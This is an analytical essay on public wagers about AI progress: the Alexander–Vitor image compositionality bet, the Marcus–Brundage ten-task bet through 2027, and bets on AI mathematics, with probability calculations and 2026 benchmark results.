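Three years before the argument over Apple's puzzles, Scott Alexander and a reader who commented as Vitor did agree on a test. OpenAI had just released the image generator DALL-E 2, which usually drew the things people asked for but often put an object or a color in the wrong place. Researchers call the ability to combine these elements correctly compositionality.

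Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes, perhaps within months. Vitor thought they went to "the very heart of the issue," because DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world. He considered the problem "AI-complete," meaning roughly as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet on it.

In *My Bet*, Alexander explained that he was extrapolating from a pattern. Gary Marcus would show that a language model failed at easy tasks, the next model would do most of them, and Marcus would find new ones that it failed. When Alexander retried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, a late version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had spotted a flaw in this method. Alexander had retested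 only the failures, so he could not have noticed if the new model had become worse at anything.

Alexander proposed five prompts for the bet, each with a style, a scene and a detail that was easy to misplace.

| Style | Scene | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | Woman in a library, raven on her shoulder | The raven has a key in its mouth |
| Oil painting | Man in a factory, looking at a cat | The cat wears a top hat |
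| Digital art | Child riding a llama through a desert | The llama has a bell on its tail |
| 3D render | Astronaut in space, holding a fox | The fox wears lipstick |
| Pixel art | Farmer in a cathedral, holding a basketball | The ball is red |

On June 1, 2025, they would run each prompt ten times on the best image model available, which Alexander could choose. He would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

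### Three years of scoring

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed with the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right, and a third in its eleventh image, one image too late to count. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because he thought the substitution had made that prompt harder.

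Many readers disagreed with his scoring. Edwin Chen runs Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, and he had ten of its raters check the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly over the llama, because some saw a globe near its rear where Alexander saw a bell on its tail. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms.

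Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures. Nobody who saw the basketball picture mentioned a farmer or a cathedral, and nobody who saw the llama picture described the bell as being on its tail. This is a useful check because people who know the prompt tend to see what they expect. In a separate comparison, 20 raters who did not know which model had made each image slightly preferred DALL-E 2's attempts at the basketball prompt. Alexander had counted that prompt as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2. He withdrew his claim in *Open Thread 245*.

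*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, January 2024) reported on two newer models. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but failed every time on the other three prompts. Midjourney failed in all 50 of its images. Two of DALL-E 3's astronaut images came close, so Chen asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. They wrote that one fox was floating near the astronaut, and they took the other fox's supposed lipstick for a tongue or a cherry.

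This ruling surprised forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, and the community's forecast was 90%. Chen himself expected Alexander to win by 2025.

In July 2025, Alexander published the final result in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A reader had run the prompts on GPT-4o on June 1, and it got all five right, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

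| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The outcome in 2022 depended on wording. Alexander would have won in three months if the raters had accepted the globe as a bell on the tail, the robot as a farmer and the orange ball as red. In 2025, Gwern was willing to call GPT-4o's ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander would have won with the other four prompts even if that one had failed. The deadline mattered more than the wording. Vitor would probably have won if they had agreed on two years instead of three, since nobody seems to have reported a passing model before September 2024.

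Alexander wrote in his victory post that he and Vitor had agreed to the robots. Vitor conceded the bet but complained that Alexander had not consulted him before changing the terms, or before announcing and then withdrawing his first claim of victory. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologized in *Open Thread 390*.

### One success in ten tries

The rule was generous to the models. If a model gets each image right with probability p, and tries are independent, its chance of passing a prompt is P = 1 − (1 − p)^10. If the prompts are also equally hard, its chance of passing at least three of the five is

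10P^3(1 − P)^2 + 5P^4(1 − P) + P^5

A model that gets only one image in ten right therefore has a 65% chance of passing each prompt and a 77% chance of winning the bet.

| Right per image | Passes a prompt | Wins the bet | All five right on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 0.03% |
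| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 59% |

A model with p = 6.7% has an even chance of winning the bet, though it gets more than nine images in ten wrong. The rule therefore tested capability rather than reliability. Vitor had doubted that models would "truly" solve compositionality, which sounds more like a claim about reliability, but he accepted a much easier test.

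Real prompts vary in difficulty. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If every image had had a 22% chance of success regardless of the prompt, DALL-E 3 would have won more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine of the eleven correct images were of the cat. Requiring success on three different prompts prevented a model from winning by being very good at only one. Under a stricter rule requiring nine correct images in ten, DALL-E 3 would have passed only the cat prompt.

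GPT-4o did much better than the rule required. A model that is right 10% of the time would get all five prompts right on the first try about once in 100,000 attempts, and a model that is right 55% of the time would do so about 5% of the time. GPT-4o's success rate on these prompts was therefore probably well above half, but five images are too few to tell whether it was closer to 70% or 99%, or how the model would do on other prompts.

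### Marcus's reply

Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality." The bet's terms had not mentioned mastery, and in 2022 he had explicitly declined to claim that Imagen had fully achieved it. The next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet and that image models had improved. But Marcus accused him of proving the modest claim that a model could handle certain prompts, then celebrating a much larger one.

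Marcus had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was a bad test. He argued that developers can fix any known problem by creating training data for it, without giving the model a general ability. These prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures made to match them might have been in GPT-4o's training data. Even if they were not, he said, a few correct outputs are weak evidence of how the model produced them, because very different mechanisms can give the same answer.

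Marcus also found new failures. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle. It failed all four times. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle still had a wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its own pictures when he asked it to find the mistakes. Marcus said he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures. He predicted that people would still find such failures easily at the end of 2027, and attributed them to "limitations inherent in LLMs."

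Marcus took GPT-4o's success on old prompts and its failure on new ones as a sign that its ability was fragile. But his stage prompt was harder as well as newer. It described five characters, each with an unusual feature, while the prompts in the bet had one or two characters and usually one odd detail. Separating the effects of novelty and difficulty would require new prompts that were no harder than the old ones. Alexander said that GPT-4o succeeded on such prompts too, though he cited only one example. Marcus himself gave another, in which GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. These examples suggest that contamination does not explain the whole improvement, but nobody seems to have tested enough matched prompts to measure how much it contributed.

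On the day Alexander declared victory, Davis (2025) provided more systematic evidence in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. He gave GPT-4o 17 tests that he had tried on ChatGPT eight months earlier, allowing three attempts at each and explaining what was wrong after every failure. The number of failed tests fell from eleven to four. GPT-4o could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but when asked for an airplane with eagle's wings, it still added an ordinary pair. Several of the remaining failures involved how things work, such as a full coffee cup with open holes in its sides and a bicycle whose chain it could not draw properly once the wheels were off. These tests were also public, so the results do not rule out contamination, but Davis had no reason to exaggerate the progress.

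Marcus made his most direct statement of what he wanted two weeks before Alexander's post. In *Image generation*, he wrote that people can get the picture they want by fiddling with prompts, but that they "can't count on the system to correctly interpret any given prompt." He was asking for reliability, and Alexander could win the bet without showing it, because one success in ten was enough.

### Alexander's case

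Alexander believes that "real understanding" is pattern matching at a deeper level, so people and models differ in degree. He argues that whenever someone has named a task that supposedly requires real understanding, a later model has done it by matching patterns better. For example, GPT-2 could not add two trophies and one trophy, and DALL-E 2 could not put lipstick on a fox, but bigger models soon could. This record is a reason to doubt that any particular failure shows a permanent limit.

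The bet's result is weaker evidence against what Marcus predicted, because newer models could overcome every failure he names while he keeps finding new ones just as quickly. In 2022, Alexander acknowledged that Marcus might still be right that AI lacks some kind of intelligence, and claimed only that none of Marcus's examples had demonstrated this.

Alexander also reported a prompt that GPT-4o failed. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper about the bet, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get everything right at once, although it had drawn most of these elements separately. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away once models could plan a picture, draw part of it, and check the prompt before continuing.

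### The image models of 2026

OpenAI took a step in this direction in April 2026. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reported that the new model was the company's first image model to reason before drawing and could double-check its output. Days later, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, shared a picture it had made of a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. A horse riding an astronaut had been Marcus's best-known example of what image models could not draw, and Google's Imagen 4 had failed at it in all four attempts in June 2025. Image models took longer to overcome this limitation than the year or two that Alexander's pattern would suggest.

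In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus tested Images 2.0 on labeled diagrams. It labeled the large rear gear of a bicycle as the brake and made worse mistakes on a tandem, though he admitted that the average person could not complete the tandem drawing either. These mistakes concern knowledge of bicycles more than the ability to put described things in the right places, which Vitor and Alexander had disagreed about.

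Two benchmarks from October 2026 provide better evidence for his prediction. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested whether four models could draw scenes of plain colored cubes, spheres and cylinders that obeyed written rules. The best model satisfied 98% of rules about single objects. The best result was 53% on conditional rules about several objects, such as one that lets only red objects stand to the right of another. The best model's accuracy was 84% on prompts with one rule and 20% on prompts with several, up to a maximum of six. A model that satisfied each of six rules 84% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six about 35% of the time, so combining rules may make each one harder to satisfy. The prompts require no specialist knowledge, and a teenager could see most of the mistakes.

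*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible but easy to check. One is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a picture of a boat's compass with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 23.9% of the time. Scores on GenEval, an older and easier test, had risen from 61% in 2023 to about 90%.

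| OpenAI system on GenOlympiad | Pictures that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% |

Hu and colleagues looked for difficult prompts, so these scores do not measure how often models fail at ordinary requests. They do show that failures were easy to find in late 2026, as Marcus had predicted, with a year still to go. But Hu and colleagues had to ask for 23 dice with a particular total, whereas in 2022 an ordinary reader could make the best model fail by asking for a llama and a bell.

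The table also casts doubt on Marcus's explanation. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, but adding a language model should not have helped much if the main obstacle were a limit inherent in language models. The score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that required a calculation first, such as the dice prompt, but did not improve on spatial reasoning. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out what to draw, as Alexander had guessed. Marcus could reply that GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program, the kind of hybrid method he has long recommended.

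In 2025 Marcus offered Alexander another bet, separate from his existing one with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks by the end of 2027. They would need to define when failures are "easy to find". A neutral person could write 20 new prompts on the day of the test, none more complicated than the five from 2022, and a model would pass a prompt only if nine images in ten were correct. Marcus would win if the best model failed more than a few prompts. He might object that this excludes harder prompts like his stage scene, and Alexander might object to including prompts that most human illustrators would get wrong. They would have to agree on which kinds of prompts to allow before running any model.

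## The Marcus–Brundage bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had been looking for an opponent since 2022, when Elon Musk tweeted that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by then. He listed five things he thought AI still could not do in 2029: explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three.

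The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters soon brought the total to $500,000. Dialogue Review's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk* describes the offer as even money. Musk did not reply. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not be. The investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million, as Marcus announced in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not reply to this offer either.

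Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that he was only guessing. But silence is weak evidence of what someone believes. They admitted that half a million dollars was "chump change" to Musk, so he had little reason even to study the terms. Marcus also wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he would not have taken the 2024 bet in Musk's place. Marcus could win that bet by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not.

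Musk didn't respond to either bet, though he would probably have lost one and forecasters later expected him to win the other. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, rated his claim about the end of 2025 "mostly false." But in early 2025, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

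An offer also reveals less than a bet about the person who makes it. A prediction market gave Musk a 7% chance of accepting in 2024, and Marcus agreed that he wouldn't. At those odds, the average loss from a $1 million offer is at most $70,000, even if the person making it is certain to lose the bet. The offers were still useful because they produced written tasks that other people could forecast. Four of the five tasks from 2022 reappeared when Marcus finally found an opponent.

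### The terms of the bet

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, expected rapid progress. On December 30, he and Marcus published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform eight of them by the end of 2027. The two left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the result would not depend on robotics.

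| | Offer to Musk, 2022 | Bet with Brundage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Tasks the optimist needs | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Prize-level tasks he must win | None | At least 1 |
| Optimist's break-even probability | 50% | 91% |

Brundage therefore accepted a harder test, with an earlier deadline and at worse odds, than the one Musk had ignored.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges can consult anyone they like and may take months, so the verdict might not come until well into 2028. They must consider whether each task was feasible at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. The terms do not specify whether that budget covers preparing a system or applies separately to each film it watches and each book it writes. Some tailoring to a task is allowed, but ten completely separate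 systems would not count.

A task can count in Brundage's favor even if no AI system has performed it. Marcus and Brundage did not want AI to fail a task simply because no company had seen a reason to try it. If Brundage asks the judges to count a task that nobody has demonstrated, they will have to estimate whether a system could have done it. This makes their job harder than in Koch's bet about consciousness, where an unclear result counted against Koch.

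Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average, while Marcus needs only about 9%. An update to the terms warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Marcus gave his view in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

We can infer less about Brundage from the odds than it seems, because neither man will win any money. Both have pledged to donate their sums whatever happens, so charities will get $22,000 and the winner will choose which ones. If each man would otherwise have given his donation to his own favorite charity, Brundage is risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, and his break-even probability is still 91%. But losing matters less to him than it would in an ordinary bet. For example, if he thinks a dollar does 80%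 as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400.

At those stakes, reputation may matter more than the donations. If Brundage values being publicly right at $10,000 and dislikes being publicly wrong just as much, he stands to lose the equivalent of $14,000 or gain $10,400, and his break-even probability drops from 91% to 57%. The $10,000 figure is invented, but it shows why accepting 10:1 odds does not prove that he was 91% confident, although the terms do attribute the odds to his "strong confidence."

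Other forecasters were much less confident. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If they were right, he would lose control of about $16,000 on average.

### Reliability and prize-level work

Marcus and Brundage grouped the tasks by who can do them: four that they expect ordinary adults to be able to do, two that take an expert, and four at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Asking how a system could fail is more helpful for predicting the result.

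In six of the tasks, an AI system would fail mainly by making mistakes. It must summarize a film without making anything up and answer questions about a novel reliably. It must write biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and legal briefs without citing cases that don't exist. It must also write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines and translate arbitrary proofs correctly. A seventh task, learning the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours, mainly tests how quickly and broadly a system learns.

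The other three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement. These depend on a system's best work rather than its average, so a model could discard its bad drafts. If it wrote one great book in every thousand attempts, $1 million might well pay for enough attempts, but the model would also have to pick out the great one itself, because the terms allow little human help.

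Brundage needs eight tasks to win the bet, so even if he wins the other seven, he also needs one of these three prize-level tasks. For each of the seven he loses, he needs one more of the three.

| Tasks Brundage wins among the other seven | Prize-level tasks he then needs |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 or fewer | He loses |

Suppose Brundage had a 95% chance of winning each of the seven other tasks, and that all the results were independent. He would win all seven about 70% of the time. To have a 91% chance of winning the whole bet, he would also need about a 73% chance on each prize-level task. The results are not independent, since a much better model would probably improve at several tasks at once. Even so, anyone as confident as the odds imply must think prize-level work is likely. One early commenter thought such work went beyond AGI and was close to superhuman intelligence,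 and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

### Rewriting the mathematics task

The mathematics task originally required AI to convert "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into symbolic form. Mathematicians call this formalization, and many use Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The original wording set no required success rate and no limit on background material, although a two-page proof may rely on a theorem whose proof takes up hundreds of pages elsewhere.

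Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about how the task was set up. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) describes him as generally seen as a skeptic who pushes back against hype. He discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had written the task, and their solution became part of the bet. The test now uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI must formalize all 20. The papers can quote only results that are already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to them by reading at most N extra pages. The published terms leave the value of N to be announced.

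The change made the papers easier but the required score very strict. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and it would need to succeed on about 96.6% for an even chance. Manifold's *In 2029 will any AI be able to take*, a prediction market based on Marcus's 2022 wording, instead counts the task as done if AI can formalize at least 75% of the proofs in the mathematics sections of a large online archive in 2029. A system that just met that standard would pass the Litt–Davis test about 0.3% of the time.

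### The ten tasks in December 2026

In *Review of past predictions*, published days after the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. A year later he wrote that none had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)." His prediction was right by that count, but if he wasn't sure whether the score was closer to four or zero, judges will not find it easy to score the tasks either.

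| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow and summarize a new film | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Up to the judges |
| Learn almost any new video game | Open |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Up to the judges |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not met |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not met |
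| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Up to the judges |
| Formalize 20 mathematics papers out of 20 | Nearly met |

The novel task is easier than the film task because it needs only text. *2025 in AI predictions* said that AI might already have passed the reading comprehension task by the end of 2025, though it did not find four tasks that AI had solved. Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of managing a similar task before 2030. The judges will mainly have to decide how many wrong answers "reliably" allows.

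Films are harder to assess. In July 2025, Marcus commented on Astral Codex Ten that "of course" nobody had solved his film challenge, which dates from 2014. Readers replied that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini model about a video, and that a model could read a transcript of the dialogue. But a transcript leaves out the acting and camera work, and a model may have learned about a famous series from online discussions. One reader therefore suggested testing models on an unpublished script. A film released after the model's training ended would also work, if the model could not look up reviews.

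Another reader wanted to test whether a model knows when to laugh by marking where they laughed at an obscure episode of *The Simpsons*, asking Gemini to mark the funny places in the script, and comparing the two. They gave up because they couldn't find a script that matched the episode. The ban on making anything up is also demanding. If a summary contains 30 statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the whole summary has only a 74% chance of being fully accurate.

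**Biographies and legal briefs.** The wording is more forgiving for biographies, which must avoid only "obvious" hallucinations. An amendment asks for the length and quality of obituaries in The New York Times, so an accurate but dull biography would fail. For legal briefs, a program could check that every cited case exists, which should be well within the cost limit. The judges would then have to decide whether the brief was cogent and persuasive, perhaps by asking lawyers to compare it with human briefs in a blind test. They would also have to decide how many briefs to test, because the terms do not specify a number. A system that invents a case in one brief out of 50 would pass a test of one brief 98% of the time and a test of 50 briefs 36% of the time.

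**Video games.** Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, reported in August that Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and that Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Finishing either game goes beyond the basics, but neither game is new, and 50 hours is too long if the limit is a few hours.

Results on Slay the Spire 2, a newer strategy card game, are closer to what the bet requires. AI agents won six out of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Brundage could argue that winning at the lowest difficulty means the agents had mastered the basics. However, they used software built for that game, while the bet covers almost any game. Cotra had asked for something harder, a win rate comparable to a top player's after 50 hours, and judged that AI had not reached it.

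**Code.** The length of a program is no longer the obstacle. In January, Willison (2026) wrote about a basic web browser of 20,000 lines that an engineer and one AI agent had built in three days. It displayed Willison's website well but left out a picture, apparently because of an intermittent bug. The bet requires bug-free code, and the system must work from a written description or with a non-expert user rather than a talented engineer.

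In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the author asked Claude Code to reproduce an interactive web interface for a complex economic model. The interface worked, but its many factual errors and missing parts made it unusable. The author put the chance of AI succeeding on the first try at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027, when the bet ends.

A standard of zero bugs is extremely strict for a long program. If each line independently had a 99.99% chance of being correct, a 10,000-line program would have a 37% chance of being bug-free. To raise that chance to 90%, a system could make only about one error in every 95,000 lines. Few human programmers could do that without extensive testing, and the judges may decide that "bug-free" means as good as careful professional work.

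**Mathematical proofs.** Progress was very fast in 2026. In June, *LeanMarathon* (2026) still described verifying an entire research paper as "largely open." The same month, *Beyond the Library* (2026) reported formalizing the main theorems of seven papers. By October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong was formalizing long papers with ordinary $200 subscriptions. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that one 145-page paper took about 36 hours. He uses a leading model to coordinate up to twelve others, most of them cheap. The cheapest gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models fix the rest.

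AI has also formalized some of the hardest proofs in mathematics. *AIProver* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has completely formalized Fermat's last theorem, and Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, notes that the company Axiom has done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which has the longest proof in mathematics. In a November guide, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide a basic set of prompts that they say can formalize any paper under 150 pages, as long as it relies only on its own content and Lean's main library. This claim is close to the wording of the bet.

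*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build definitions and lemmas that the library lacked. The Litt–Davis rule removes much of that difficulty by limiting how far a paper can be from existing libraries.

The remaining problem is that Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement means the same as the original. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the one in the bet. The system formalized 20 papers, and Lean accepted all 20. Four experts then compared the results with the originals and judged 473 of 494 statements (95.7%) faithful. In one unfaithful statement, the system had assumed key facts that it was supposed to prove. The 21 errors were in seven papers, so if a single unfaithful statement fails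 a paper, the system got 13 of 20 right. A system that got each paper right 65% of the time would get all 20 right about once in 5,500 attempts.

There are reasons to expect a better score in the actual test. Bai and colleagues did not use the strongest model available in November, and the cost was far below the limit. The 20 papers took about 2.2 billion tokens, so $1 million would cover them even at $450 per million tokens. The experts were able to repair every error they found, and the judges might allow such repairs because the terms require "little or no human involvement" only for the three prize-level tasks. But all 20 papers were about optimization, and the bet calls for different areas.

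In December, Google DeepMind released a far larger collection that covers many areas. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reports an outside count of 27,939 formalized papers. Some assume well-known theorems because the library doesn't yet have proofs of them, which the Litt–Davis rule might not allow. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful.

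That checking will take up much of the judges' time. Blanchet (2026), in *PaperFormalizer*, points out that only the author knows a statement's intended meaning, and describes a system that asks the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading. Some of the 20 papers may also be wrong. *Beyond the Library* found a gap in a published proof. A system that correctly refused to formalize a faulty proof would score 19 out of 20 unless the judges replaced the paper. If these questions are settled, AI could probably pass well before the deadline.

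**Books and screenplays.** Cotra remarked in August on "how poor AI agents' writing still is" while discussing whether they could write up their own mathematical results. She also reported that AI had clearly not met one of her harder forecasts, that it could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure game as good as one she admires. A great novel or screenplay differs from a text adventure, but it also requires a long, original story that stays good throughout. Marcus is in a strong position on both tasks, and if he wins them, Brundage must win all the other eight.

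**Scientific discoveries.** Of the tasks that require prize-level work, Brundage has the best chance at the Nobel one. He can point to AI's recent results in mathematics, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a "scientific discovery," whether it was "paradigm-shifting," and how much people had helped. If they accepted it and read the other seven tasks generously, they could already give Brundage the eight he needs. If they rejected it, he would need an AI discovery in another science, or a great book or screenplay, within 13 months.

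At a technology conference in Dubai in December 2026, Marcus again said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

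## Bets on AI mathematics

Litt, who helped rewrite the proof task in Marcus's bet, had already bet in March 2025 that AI would not be writing top-level mathematics papers by itself by 2030. He conceded in August 2026, before any AI had met the terms. Two AI safety researchers had earlier recorded forecasts about a contest for high school students. The more doubtful of the two also lost, but that result settled much less.

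### A gold medal by 2025

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad has six problems, with about an hour and a half for each. The two had been arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano thought several years of very fast economic growth might come first, while Yudkowsky thought the most dangerous AI could arrive without that warning.

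Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Under the terms in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the developers had to build the system before the contest, and it had to be capable of winning gold within the time limits. The market would pay out as soon as either man acknowledged a success. In July 2025, internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at the gold-medal level, and Christiano confirmed the result.

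The two men had staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given the event twice Christiano's probability, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky 67% of that trust. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, and Christiano's share would have risen to only 52%. Christiano added that neither of them had studied the question carefully, so onlookers could reasonably update less. Yudkowsky's forecast of "above 16%" was also ambiguous, since it might have meant 17% or 60%. Christiano invited him to name a higher number, because Yudkowsky would then lose more credibility if AI failed, but eventually treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

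A gold medal was also a noisy measure. In some years four correct solutions are enough, and some years' problems suit brute-force computation. Christiano was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem, giving it less than a 4% chance of doing so. Both models solved five problems in 2025 and failed the sixth, which the two men's definition would normally treat as the hardest. His forecast about the hardest problem therefore held, even though his forecast about the gold medal was wrong.

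None of this tested the larger dispute, because a gold medal in 2025 is compatible with both steady progress and sudden jumps. Christiano had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that both would be taking a risk, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days." He offered to give a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the end of the world was visibly close, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

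### The terms of Litt's bet

Litt drew a cautious conclusion from the Olympiad results. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that research takes months or years, and he expected models to struggle with long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data.

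Four months earlier, Litt had complained on social media about exaggerated claims for AI, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu had proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those 3:1 odds, the bet made financial sense for Besiroglu if he thought AI had more than a 25% chance of succeeding, and for Litt if he thought it had less. Besiroglu thought his chances were slightly below even. If he meant 45%, his expected gain was $200.

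Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms for a prediction market in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Litt summarized them in less detail in a February 2026 essay quoted by Marginal Revolution.

| | Litt's essay | Prediction market page |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Mathematics | Number theory |
| Quality | The best few papers published in 2025 | Papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 |
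| Cost | Comparable to human experts | $100,000 of computing per paper |
| Human help | AI works autonomously | No detailed guidance on the mathematics |
| Judge | Litt | Litt |

The essay's version of the bet allows more fields than the market page's but sets a higher standard for quality. The *Annals* is a top journal, but one trader estimated that it publishes around 40 papers a year, and most of those cannot be among the best few. A strong AI paper in combinatorics might therefore win the essay's bet but lose the market page's. The cost limits are closer than they look, because Litt explained that $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce such a paper.

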